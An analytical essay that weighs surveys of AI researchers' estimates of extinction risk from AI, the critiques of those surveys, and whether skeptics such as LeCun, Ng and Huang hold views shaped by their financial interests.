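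Nearly all of them answered two questions that mentioned extinction. For the first, they had to suppose that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The worst outcome, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", received a median of 5% and a mean of 9%. The second question had three versions, and AI Impacts randomly gave each person one of them.

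| What is the probability that... | Answers | Median | Share who said 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment"? | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| human inability to control advanced AI causes it? | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| future AI advances cause it within 100 years? | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The mean for the first version was 16.2%, more than three times the median, because a minority gave very high answers.

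These results aren't quite consistent. Losing control of AI is only one way that AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction from AI overall. Yet the group asked about loss of control gave a median twice as high. The inconsistency is smaller than it looks, because people tend to answer in round numbers. The share who said 10% or more was only four percentage points higher in that group, which was just enough to move the median from 5% to 10%.

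The median for extremely bad outcomes was also 5% in 2016 and 2022. The mean fell from 14% in the summer of 2022 to 9% in October 2023, so researchers seem to have become slightly less alarmed while ChatGPT and the open letters made AI risk famous. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but its *FAQ*, which Katja Grace wrote after a journal published the 2023 results in October 2025, lists the new results as "coming soon", and the 2023 round remains the latest available.

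Other answers suggest that the typical respondent agreed with neither Ng nor Hinton. About two-thirds thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. More than half said that concerns about future AI risks come largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research, which is close to Ng's view. But 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. And 54% thought Stuart Russell's argument, that advanced AI will give you exactly what you ask for rather than what you want, points to a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, though they didn't think it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI.

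Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts leaned towards LeCun on whether AI would seek power. Of the eleven traits the survey listed that some of the best AI systems might have by 2043, taking action to gain power was the only one that the median respondent thought less likely than not.

### Does the survey exaggerate concern?

After the 2022 round of the AI Impacts survey, a widely repeated headline claimed that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction from failure to control AI. A column in Communications of the ACM reports that Melanie Mitchell found only 162 people had answered that question, so "half" meant 81 people. The column puts the total number of respondents at 4,271, but that is about how many people AI Impacts invited, and 738 took part.

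AI Impacts had chosen the 162 at random from the people taking the survey, so that each person had fewer questions to answer. The result from a random sample of that size is usually within about eight percentage points of the result for the whole group. When 661 people answered the same question in 2023, the share who said 10% or more was almost unchanged at 51%. Mitchell was right to object to a headline about "AI researchers" that rested on so few people, but the small sample doesn't explain the result.

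Other critics think the questions themselves bias respondents towards worry. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 survey and declined to take it. He told Scientific American for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many questions came from an "AI-doomer" perspective and that some required people to assume machines will eventually outperform humans at everything. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and regretted it, because the questions about extinction didn't specify how it would happen.

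Dietterich's point about the assumption applies to the question with five outcomes but not to the three versions in the table, where respondents who doubted that anyone would build such machines could give a low number. The medians there were as high or higher, so the assumption can't explain the 5%. Van Erven's complaint is harder to answer. People who give the same number may be imagining a rogue machine, an engineered virus or a dictator. Grace accepts that it isn't clear which disasters they have in mind, and she suspects that many are thinking of something other than literal extinction.

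O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) ran the other large survey, at University College London (UCL). In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, they object to asking for probabilities at all. They argue that AI Impacts treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, which hides how varied and uncertain their views are. They also note that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk. AI Impacts' funders include Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that critics of EA often cite.

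Grace replies that AI Impacts could easily get funding for this work, so it had little reason to please anyone. She also says that half the respondents considered everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before any question mentioned extinction. Her best argument is that the guesses matter even if they are bad forecasts. People used to say that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk, which would let the public relax if it were true, but the survey shows that it is false.

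### Who answered?

Most of the people AI Impacts contacted didn't take part, and if they think differently from those who did, the 5% median could be wrong. Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, ignored her invitation. She suspects that junior researchers and people keen to be heard are more likely to reply, and she objects that AI Impacts left out the leading AI ethics conferences.

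Grace and colleagues found that senior researchers gave much the same estimates as junior ones. Of the people who started the survey, 95% finished it, so few can have quit in protest at the mention of extinction. About 10% of respondents had a particular interest in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. The median estimate was still 5% among people who had thought about the subject little or very little. This is good evidence that AI safety enthusiasts didn't create the result, but it also means that many answers came from people who had hardly considered the question.

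Skeptics might still have avoided the survey. In 2024 AI Impacts asked people who had declined it for their reasons, and two of the 12 who replied said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research. One worry was that long-term risks would draw attention away from present problems. Grace thinks that at most roughly 10% of non-respondents stayed out because of their opinions.

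Suppose that figure is right and that all of those people would have put extremely bad outcomes below 5%. If the other nonrespondents resemble the respondents, the share of researchers who put such outcomes at 5% or more would fall from 58% to about 53%, and the median would barely move. But 12 replies are weak evidence. If people who saw a risk of 5% or more were twice as likely to take the survey as everyone else, the true share would be about 41%, and the median would be below 5%. The vague invitation and the payments make such a large difference in response rates unlikely but don't rule it out.

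The biases that AI Impacts could measure point in different directions. Women replied two-thirds as often as average and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who took their first degree in Asia also replied less often, but they gave higher estimates of extinction or disempowerment.

### What does 5% mean to someone who isn't a forecaster?

Few AI researchers have practice at estimating rare events, and some may write 5% when they mean "very unlikely". In an extreme case, American graduates' estimates of extinction risk from AI were nearly a million times lower when Karger and colleagues, who study forecasting, first showed them the odds of some unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X".

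Grace replies that a researcher whose real guess was one in a million would probably enter 0% or 1% rather than 5%. She adds that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or slightly higher numbers. Her first point is persuasive, but the second is weaker because people who find the danger plausible have more reason to keep thinking about it.

Some of the respondents' other forecasts were unreliable. AI Impacts asked one group when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked another group the same about every occupation. The two questions mean almost the same thing, yet the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. The respondents also expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could produce publishable mathematical theorems, though it can already produce such theorems.

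A bad forecast can still be a sincere opinion, so these errors matter less for counting skeptics than for predicting the future. But people whose answers depend so much on a question's wording probably don't hold them firmly, and a researcher who says 5% may not disagree much with one who says 1%.

### What worries researchers most?

O'Donovan and colleagues avoided probabilities. Between 20 June and 22 July 2024 they invited 99,516 randomly chosen people who had recent AI papers in an online archive, and offered them no payment. About three-quarters of the people in the final sample worked at universities or research organisations.

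O'Donovan's UCL team reports a response rate of 7.6% for its survey, counting everyone who started it. AI Impacts puts the rate at 4%, which matches the 4,260 people whose answers the UCL team used. AI Impacts' own survey had a 15% response rate, counting anyone who answered a question, so 7.6% is the fairer figure to compare with it. That is still only about half of 15%, and the UCL team accepts that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to reply.

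The key question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted 3,718 written answers by hand into 51 categories, assigning up to three to each answer. Malicious use came first at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk was at 3.4%, below hype (5.1%).

The 3.4% excludes some closely related worries. Among the researchers, 4.0% named alignment and control, 2.0% the development of superintelligent or sentient systems, 1.6% unspecified safety fears, and 1.0% the loss of human agency or meaning. Together with the 3.4%, these groups make up at most 12% of researchers, since one answer could fall into several categories. Even on this broader count, the great majority were most concerned about something else.

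The UCL team's own summary, Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, answers its title with "Our survey suggests not". That goes too far, because a researcher who is asked what worries them most could name a flood of misinformation, which they think almost certain, and still put the chance of extinction at 5%.

So both surveys can be right about the same people. AI Impacts found a similar order of priorities when it asked how much concern eleven scenarios deserved. Of its respondents, 86% said false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals ranked seventh. The UCL result is strong evidence that AI researchers in general don't see extinction as the main problem with AI, but much weaker evidence that they think the risk is negligible.

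The UCL survey also suggests that researchers who think artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable are more likely to worry about existential risk. Half of the respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable, and a quarter disagreed. About 5% of those who agreed named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who disagreed, who were far more likely to name hype.

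Many researchers seem to share LeCun's doubts about current methods. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in which 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. But a researcher can have those doubts without being as confident as LeCun about safety. In AI Impacts' survey, the typical respondent thought machines that could do every task were decades away and still gave a 5% chance of disaster.

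### Do researchers want to slow down?

In 2023 AI Impacts asked respondents what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Slower progress was the choice of 35%, 39% chose faster progress, and the rest chose the current speed. In the UCL survey a year later, about four in ten opposed developing AI as quickly as possible and 29% supported it, according to Tech Brew (2025).

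Opinion may have shifted since then. In the survey that Sandle covered on 7 November 2026, more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. This would be a big change from 35% if the surveys were comparable. But frontier development means work on the most advanced models, and a researcher could want that to slow down while welcoming faster progress elsewhere. Readers can't tell whether the difference reflects a trend without knowing how the new survey recruited people and what it asked them. Some respondents may also want a slowdown because of job losses or cyberattacks rather than extinction.

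### Lower bars and narrower groups

Some recent numbers look far more alarming. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late 2025 survey of 272 experts on 24 kinds of risk from AI. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of leading to catastrophe within five years if governments and companies carried on as usual. For AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design, their average estimate was 21.5%.

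However, "catastrophic" here meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. Both thresholds fall far short of extinction, since a million deaths is about one in 8,000 of the people alive today and a single severe hurricane can do $100 billion of damage. The list also included risks such as inequality and unemployment. Ng, who has long worried about job losses, could agree with much of it and still think extinction absurd. The panel also included people who weren't machine learning researchers, and because its members read each other's reasons, their final answers are less independent than those in an ordinary survey.

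People who work on existential risk give much higher estimates of the outcomes that Ng dismisses. In February 2026, 59 people due to attend a summit for leaders in that field estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their median estimate was 25%, and nine said 70% or more. The lowest answer was 5%, which is the median among AI researchers. The question didn't mention AI, so the estimates may include other causes. Like the alignment researchers' median of 30%, this result is weak evidence of what AI researchers in general believe, because worried people are more likely to choose this work.

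Grace and colleagues also collect results from earlier surveys. Zhang and colleagues asked machine learning authors in 2019 about the long-run effects of human-level AI. Karger and colleagues ran a forecasting tournament in 2022 that included superforecasters and AI experts.

| Who answered | When | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 superforecasters | 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
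| AI experts in the same tournament | 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Authors at two machine learning conferences (524 took part) | 2019 | "extremely bad" long-run effects of human-level AI | 2% |
| 2,704 authors from six AI venues | 2023 | "extremely bad" long-run effects of AI that can do every task | 5% |
| 59 leaders in existential risk and AI safety | 2026 | extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 | 25% |

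AI researchers' risk estimates are well above those of superforecasters and well below those of people who work on existential risk, though the outcomes the groups estimated differ too much for an exact comparison.

The best survey result for the skeptics comes from researchers in natural language processing, the field that LLMs belong to. In a 2022 survey by Michael and colleagues, 36% of them agreed it was plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. But only 327 of the 6,323 people in the target group took part, and the survey came before the release of ChatGPT late that year. Some respondents who didn't call such a catastrophe plausible might still have given it a 2% chance.

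### How typical are Ng and Hinton?

Very low estimates were a minority view among the AI researchers who answered in 2023, but not a rare one. On the question with five outcomes, 42% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 5%. Anyone who agreed with Ng's figure of one in ten million would presumably have entered zero. Since 64% gave some probability to both the best and the worst outcome, at most 36% can have given zero to the worst. The share is lower if some of that 36% ruled out only the best outcome.

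Hinton's public estimate of 10–20% is not unusual either, since 38% of respondents gave 10% or more on the same question. His private estimate of more than 50% is much less common. The average answer was 9%. The 38% who said at least 10%, together with the 20% who said at least 5% but less than 10%, account for at least 4.8 points of that average, leaving at most about 4.2. Every 1% of respondents who said 50% instead of 10% would add 0.4 points to the average, so no more than about one respondent in ten can have said 50% or more.

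The limit is looser on the main extinction question, where the mean was 16.2%. By the same reasoning, up to about 28% of respondents could have answered 50% or more. People may give lower numbers when they have to divide 100% among several outcomes, and nobody knows which way of asking better captures what they believe.

A randomly chosen respondent would therefore be more likely to see a small but real risk than to agree with either Ng or Hinton's private view. The answers don't settle whether the risk is in fact small. Although there are thousands of them, they aren't fully independent, because the respondents share training, conferences and news, and many had barely thought about the subject. Experts in training neural networks may also know little about the politics, security and economics that would help determine whether a dangerous system did lasting harm.

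The answers are also old for such a fast-moving field. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) gives one academic's impressions of an event that FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, held in October 2026. The academics there disliked speculating about the future, which the author traces to the AI winters. But the author also finds it very hard now to name a concrete task that AI researchers are sure AI won't be able to do soon. If that is typical, fewer researchers today would give Mitchell's reason for doubt, that such AI is still far off. LeCun's reason, that engineers will make it safe, may have lost no support. The published surveys don't count the two kinds of skeptic separately.

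## Do financial interests explain the skepticism?

Ng says that many people who warn of extinction have something to gain. He and LeCun have a financial interest too, since both have spent much of their careers at companies that profit from AI. If money explains their opinions, outsiders can learn little about the danger from them. Their opinions would also be less independent of each other, because the same interest could lead both men to play down the risk whether or not it was real.

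Knowing where researchers work isn't enough to tell whether financial interests explain their skepticism, because AI companies don't all profit from the same beliefs. Most of them gain if customers and investors stop worrying about extinction. But doubt about LLMs hurts companies that sell them and helps companies that sell alternatives. A company also has a commercial reason to oppose new rules that would bind it, but less reason if the burden would fall mostly on its larger competitors.

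### What do the skeptics stand to gain?

LeCun did research at AT&T and NEC, became a professor at New York University in 2003 and joined Facebook, now Meta, in 2013, according to the World Economic Forum's short biography, *Yann LeCun*. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to start AMI Labs, which raised $1.03 billion in March 2026. The company was less than three months old, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026), so investors were mostly betting on its staff and its premise. The AMI Labs website states that premise as "real intelligence does not start in language".

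At Meta, LeCun stood to gain from doubt about extinction and from opposition to rules on models, because new rules could have stopped Meta from continuing to release its Llama LLMs for anyone to use. His doubts about LLMs were awkward for Meta, which was investing heavily in them, but they are the sales pitch at AMI Labs. Fear of LLMs might even help him now, since AMI promises systems that are "controllable and safe". LeCun calls LLMs unsafe, but he doesn't claim that they may kill everyone and that only his design can prevent it, as a purely self-interested founder could tell investors.

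Ng sits on Amazon's board, and the company's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders & Proxy Statement* (2026) has the fullest record of his positions. He also runs AI Fund, which starts companies with entrepreneurs and describes its mission as "accelerating the adoption of AI". It raised $175 million for its first fund and about $190 million for its second. Its companies build on large models that other firms train. Ng therefore gains from public confidence in AI and from cheap, widely available models, and doubts about LLMs are bad for his business.

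Ng's views on regulation fit his interests less neatly. Rules on models would apply to the companies that supply AI Fund's startups, and might raise prices or end free releases. But Ng wants governments to regulate uses such as medicine and lending instead, which could restrict AI Fund's own investments in healthcare and financial services. A cynic might reply that he is conceding little, because those industries already have strict rules.

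Andrew Ng also has a teaching business. He chairs Coursera, an online course company that he traces on his website to a machine learning class he offered to more than 100,000 students in 2011. Coursera and DeepLearning.AI do best if people find AI useful but expect to keep their jobs, because few would pay to learn a skill that machines were about to make worthless. That gives Ng a motive to say AI is limited, and a weaker one to say it won't kill everyone.

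Ng's gain from his Amazon seat is harder to judge. Nolan (2026), in *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic*, describes Anthropic as one of Amazon's largest bets, and The Next Web's *Amazon’s best quarter in years* puts Amazon's paper gain on it at $16.8 billion in one quarter of 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, is among the most prominent people warning of catastrophe. So when Ng accuses the industry of spreading fear for publicity, he is also accusing a company whose success makes Amazon richer. But a slowdown could hurt the same investment, so Amazon's shareholders also have reasons to dislike the warnings.

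Mitchell's online biography lists only academic and research posts since her doctorate in 1990, including ones at Los Alamos National Laboratory, Portland State University and the Santa Fe Institute, where she holds a named professorship. None of these employers obviously profits from the belief that extinction is unlikely or that LLMs are weak. Mitchell does have a reputation as a critic of hype, and she writes popular books about AI, but alarming books about AI sell too. She also has professional ties to the other side of the debate, having co-written a 2025 paper on building "wise" machines with Bengio and others.

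The table gives a judgement about each position. An incentive can exist without anyone acting on it.

| Position | Dates | Would doubt about extinction pay? | Would doubt about LLMs pay? | Would opposing rules on models pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun at Meta | 2013–2025 | Yes | No, once Meta was building LLMs | Yes |
| LeCun at AMI Labs | From around the end of 2025 | A little | Yes, a lot | Unclear, since rules might hit rivals harder |
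| Ng at Google Brain and Baidu | 2011–2012 and 2014–2017 | Yes | Too early to matter | Too early to matter |
| Ng at Coursera and DeepLearning.AI | Since 2012 and 2017 | A little | Unclear | Little effect |
| Ng at LandingAI (visual AI) and AI Aspire (strategy advice) | Since 2017 and 2025 | Yes | Little effect | Little effect |
| Ng at AI Fund | Since 2018 | Yes | No | Mostly |
| Ng on Amazon's board | Since April 2024 | Unclear | No | Yes |
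| Mitchell at universities and research institutes | Since 1990 | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect |

Some of the same wealthy people and companies have links to several skeptics. Cathay Capital's *Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) is Enabling the Next AI Revolution* (2026) lists the investment firm of Jeff Bezos, who chairs the Amazon board on which Ng sits, among the investors in AMI Labs. Nvidia and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, also invested, and Mitchell has won a science communication award named after Schmidt. But LeCun and Ng were dismissing the risk of extinction years before Bezos or Nvidia invested in AMI Labs, and a prize is a poor explanation for views that Mitchell has argued at length.

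### Did the views come before the money?

Muehlhauser (2016), in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*, quotes a half-joking Facebook post in which LeCun called an AI apocalypse "extremely unlikely", about ten years before he founded AMI Labs. In February 2015, Ng compared the worry to overpopulation on Mars. He had not yet started DeepLearning.AI or AI Fund, or joined Amazon's board. The companies they founded later can't have created these opinions.

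LeCun and Ng's earlier employers might have given them a financial reason to be skeptical. LeCun was already at Facebook when he wrote that post, and Ng was chief scientist at Baidu, a Chinese technology company, when he made the Mars comparison. Few people asked machine learning researchers about extinction before Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, so it means little that neither man has a well-known earlier statement.

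LeCun's doubts about LLMs are better evidence of conviction. While still at Meta, he predicted in an interview for TIME's *Yann LeCun* that the enthusiasm for LLMs would soon hit a dead end. According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, he later told the Financial Times that people at Meta wanted him to keep quiet about this. He kept saying it against his employer's commercial interest, then founded a company based on it, so the belief seems to have come before his financial stake in it. But he also had an intellectual stake, because LLMs competed with his own research on world models, and scientists can favour their own ideas even to their disadvantage.

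LeCun's change of employer is a weaker test of his views on extinction. At a Meta event in Paris in 2023, he called the threat "preposterously ridiculous", according to Digital Trends' *AI pioneer says fears of existential threat are overblown*. In May 2026, after leaving Meta, he still thought the fear was wrong, and called it "extremely destructive" because it was making some high school students depressed, according to Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026). He evidently didn't need a Meta salary to hold the view. But he had moved to another AI company, which he said would have Meta as a partner, the San Mateo Daily Journal reported. A job outside AI would have been a better test. Ng has also kept his view through several changes of job, but always while working with companies that profit from AI.

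LeCun kept defending open models, which anyone can download and modify, after Meta became less enthusiastic about them. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reports that he argued vehemently inside Meta for releasing Llama 2, and that Meta has since become less open. In 2026 he accused companies like Anthropic of lobbying to make open source illegal in effect. Meta had less to gain from his defence of open models by then, although AMI Labs also promises to publish openly. While he worked for Facebook, he also accepted in an Axios interview, *Facebook's Yann LeCun*, that society must regulate AI through broad public consensus.

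### Who else holds these views?

If money were the main reason for doubting extinction, people with no money at stake should rarely doubt it. But Mitchell has none at stake and doubts it, as do most of the skeptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's study, who were superforecasters rather than AI developers. So people can reach this conclusion without a commercial motive. Their example is weaker evidence that LeCun's optimism about engineering is free of commercial influence, because Mitchell doesn't share that optimism.

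People with the same financial interest can also hold the opposite opinion. Amodei, Altman and Musk all run companies that sell AI, and all three backed a slowdown in September 2026. LeCun told Axios "Don't listen to CEOs", attributing warnings like theirs to a "vested interest" in making their products seem powerful. It is reasonable to be cautious about what they say for this reason, since a warning that a product could end the world does imply that the product is powerful.

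LeCun is AMI's founder and executive chairman rather than its chief executive, but he has the same kind of stake. Constantin (2026), in *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble*, reports that LeCun predicted a "big bubble explosion" for AI labs unless they raised their prices, while his own company was betting that their whole approach was wrong. According to Capacity's *‘Don’t listen to CEOs’* (2026), he has told people not to listen to Amodei, Altman, Bengio, Hinton or himself about AI's effect on jobs, a subject he leaves to economists, but he hasn't made the same concession about extinction.

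A financial stake in AI therefore doesn't predict whether a founder will warn of extinction or dismiss the risk. It better predicts what founders think of LLMs. Amodei and Altman sell LLMs and expect great things of them, while LeCun sells an alternative and expects LLMs to fail. LeCun, however, formed his opinion before he had an alternative to sell.

### Jensen Huang

The views of Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, match his financial interests more closely than LeCun's or Ng's views match theirs. Nvidia has become the world's most valuable company by making the chips that much of the AI industry depends on. It supplies OpenAI and Anthropic (Axios, 2026), and slower AI development would probably mean fewer orders. In that July interview, Huang called the idea that AI will end humanity "complete nonsense". In September he told CBS that there was a "0% chance" of the world ending in 2030, as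 Hong reports.

The September statement is narrower than the July one, because a person who expects the danger in ten years might also think 2030 will pass safely. In the same interview, Huang accepted that safety concerns are legitimate and said the industry should go as fast as it can "but not faster than we should".

He was less accommodating about Hinton's estimate, which he said is "not grounded on science" (Scribner, 2026, *Enough predictions*). Hinton more or less agrees, calling such figures wild guesses. But zero is also an estimate, and a far more confident one, so if the evidence is too weak to defend 10%, it is also too weak to rule the danger out.

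Huang has suggested several motives for the warnings. He said in July that some companies wanted regulations that would benefit them. At a Goldman Sachs conference on 10 September, he said people were talking so much about cybersecurity because the industry was about to launch products, according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). He then told CBS that AI leaders wanted relief from existing laws, though he also said he didn't know what their motives were. Each suggestion may be true of somebody, but together they show how easily people can find motives for opinions they dislike.

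The Next Web's *Jensen Huang calls the AI jobs panic ‘complete nonsense’* also asks whether Huang is right or "just talking his book", meaning promoting what he has invested in. His public statements can't settle this because, unlike LeCun at Meta, he hasn't taken a position on AI risk that clearly goes against his company's interest. Contradicting his own customers might lose him some goodwill, but they still need his chips.

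Huang doesn't belong in the count of skeptical experts in any case. The convergence claim is about researchers who study how AI systems learn and behave. Huang's expertise is in designing and selling chips, which helps him judge how much computing power AI will have but not whether people could control a superintelligence. The same rule excludes Altman and Musk from the count of concerned experts. Amodei did AI research before he ran a company, so he counts as an expert, but one with a very large financial stake.

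### How do the concerned experts fare?

Hinton worked at Google, which had profited from AI for years before he became alarmed, so the company's financial interest can't explain why his opinion changed. He then quit. Fame as a critic may now give him a reason to keep warning people, but it came after he changed his mind.

Bengio's record looks more like LeCun's. Both men formed an opinion and then founded an organisation that depends on it (Bengio founded LawZero in 2025), so both now have a lot to lose by changing their minds. Bengio's warnings from before 2025 are therefore better evidence than his recent ones, just as LeCun's criticism of LLMs was better evidence when he worked for Meta.

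The evidence is least clear for people inside AI companies. Amodei profits if customers believe that LLMs are powerful. A slowdown could cost Anthropic sales or, if its critics are right, protect it from new competitors. Hubinger's interests conflict, since his employer wants to sell AI but his own job exists because alignment is unsolved. Jacob Coxon is easier to assess because he resigned before he spoke out.

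### Why an interest doesn't refute an argument

A likelihood ratio measures how strong an opinion is as evidence for a claim. It is the probability of the opinion if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose experts with nothing at stake would call the risk negligible 80% of the time if it were negligible, and 20% of the time if it were serious. Their reassurance would have a likelihood ratio of 80 to 20, or 4.

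Now suppose that half of the experts with a financial stake would call the risk negligible regardless of the truth, while the other half judge it honestly. If the risk is negligible, the probability that an expert with a stake calls it negligible is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 90%. If the risk is serious, the probability is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 60%. The ratio of these probabilities falls from 4 to 1.5. If all the experts with a stake would call the risk negligible regardless of the truth, the ratio would fall to 1, and their reassurance would not be evidence of either safety or danger.

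An opinion against the speaker's interest keeps its full value as evidence. In the same example, only the honest half would ever call the risk serious. They would do so 40% of the time if it were serious and 10% of the time if it were negligible, which again gives a ratio of 4. So LeCun's criticism of LLMs while at Meta deserves more weight than his reassurance about extinction, and Hinton's warning gains weight because he gave up his job. The percentages are invented, and nobody knows what share of real experts speak out of self-interest.

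This discount applies to opinions that people accept because of who holds them, not to arguments they can check. If Ng's estimate of one in ten million is too low because he treated connected events as almost independent, it would be just as wrong if someone with no financial stake had made it. Byrnes's objections to LeCun's guardrails are about the design, regardless of who funds it. An expert with a financial stake may leave out inconvenient evidence, but readers can look for it in opponents' replies.

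Financial interests matter most when outsiders have to take somebody's word for a claim. As he left Meta, LeCun admitted that the company had published misleading benchmark results for Llama 4, according to The Decoder. His assurance that engineers will make advanced AI as safe as jetliners also requires some trust, because nobody has yet built the guardrails it depends on.

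## What else do the skeptics have in common?

Experts who work for different employers can still make the same mistake. If several skeptics doubt that AI will cause extinction because they all accept one false premise, or because they all dislike the people who warn of it, an outsider who adds up their opinions counts one error several times.

### Severin Field's survey

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked for the beliefs behind the disagreement and asked experts how much they knew about AI safety research. Field emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses. Most of the recipients had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The rest included doctoral students, LinkedIn contacts and AI safety researchers.

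Participants rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field took the statements from objections that AI experts had raised in 42 earlier interviews. AGI here means AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

| Statement | Share who agreed | Industry average | Academic average | Safety researchers' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
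| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 3.57 | 3.27 | 1.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 2.71 | 2.93 | 1.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 3.50 | 3.09 | 2.57 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 2.29 | 2.40 | 3.57 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 3.71 | 3.95 | 4.71 |

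The answers tended to form two clusters. People who expected AI to remain a tool also tended to think that they could switch it off and that others overstate the risks. Field calls this view "AI as a controllable tool". In the opposite view, "AI as an uncontrollable agent", people worry about catastrophe and believe that advanced AI will develop a drive to preserve itself. The clusters are only tendencies, and some people held beliefs from both. Since 43% thought catastrophic risks were overstated and 77% thought researchers should be concerned about them, at least 20% must have agreed with both statements.

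The least concerned participants knew least about safety concepts, such as scalable oversight, the supervision of AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Among people who knew that concept well or fairly well, 15% thought we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others. Most participants also knew little about instrumental convergence, the idea that LeCun and Russell argued over in 2019. Field writes in the abstract that only 21% had heard of it, but the detailed results show that 21% knew it well or fairly well, another 16% knew a little, and 63% had at most heard the term.

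Field suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises, but the evidence is weak. Knowing about instrumental convergence had a correlation of only −0.23 with thinking the risks overstated, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. Some of that correlation may come from the safety researchers in the sample, who know the terminology and whose job is to worry about AI risk. Most of them came from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey.

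The groups were also small. Field's percentages imply about 18 people from industry and 10 safety researchers among the 111, and the averages in the table fit even smaller groups, of 14 and 7. In a group of seven, one person answering 5 instead of 1 would raise the average by almost 0.6. The difference between industry and academia on whether the risks are overstated could easily be due to chance, so it is poor evidence that money affects opinions.

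The correlation also can't show whether people dismiss the danger because they haven't read about it, or avoid reading about it because they have dismissed it. Field ran a small experiment that could have helped answer this. Each participant read one of four passages, chosen at random, and then rated the statements again. The passages included one by Stuart Russell on alignment and a magazine article that didn't mention extinction. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. If ignorance were the main cause of doubt, Russell's passage might have made more difference. But only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 for each passage, and a few minutes' reading can't teach someone a field.

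A skeptic could also reverse Field's explanation and attribute concern to ignorance of machine learning, because the most concerned participants knew slightly less about it. And ignorance of the arguments for risk doesn't explain the best-known skeptics' doubts. LeCun debated instrumental convergence with Russell at length, Mitchell has written about Bostrom's and Russell's thought experiments, and Ng sought out people who fear extinction and reported what they told him.

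### Do they share a premise?

LeCun and Mitchell both think that LLMs lack a humanlike understanding of the world. In The Yale Review, Mitchell quotes a 2022 essay by LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning, who wrote that a system trained on language alone "will never approximate human intelligence". An outsider who treats LeCun's and Mitchell's judgements on LLMs as separate therefore counts some of the same reasoning twice. But Mitchell also makes her own case, arguing that people learn by exploring the world with their bodies and caring about the results, while an LLM learns by predicting the next word.

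Ng disagrees with both of them. In his 2023 letter *Does AI Understand the World?*, he writes that LLMs understand the world to some extent, and that he and Hinton agreed on this when they talked. The evidence that persuaded him came from Othello, a two-player board game on an eight-by-eight grid. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves, such as "d3 c5 f6", without telling it the rules or that there was a board. When they examined the model's internal activity, they found a representation of the current position and the legal moves. Ng concluded that the model had learned what the board was like instead of just copying patterns in the lists.

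Mitchell also examined the Othello research, in a two-part post on whether LLMs have world models, and in 2026 she still thought that any world models they have are unlike ours. Ng disagrees with her about LLMs and agrees with Hinton, but he shares her doubt about extinction rather than Hinton's fear of it. So doubt about LLMs can't be what unites the skeptics. LeCun and Mitchell do share that doubt, and both would lose an important argument at once if LLMs turned out to understand the world well, while Ng would lose nothing.

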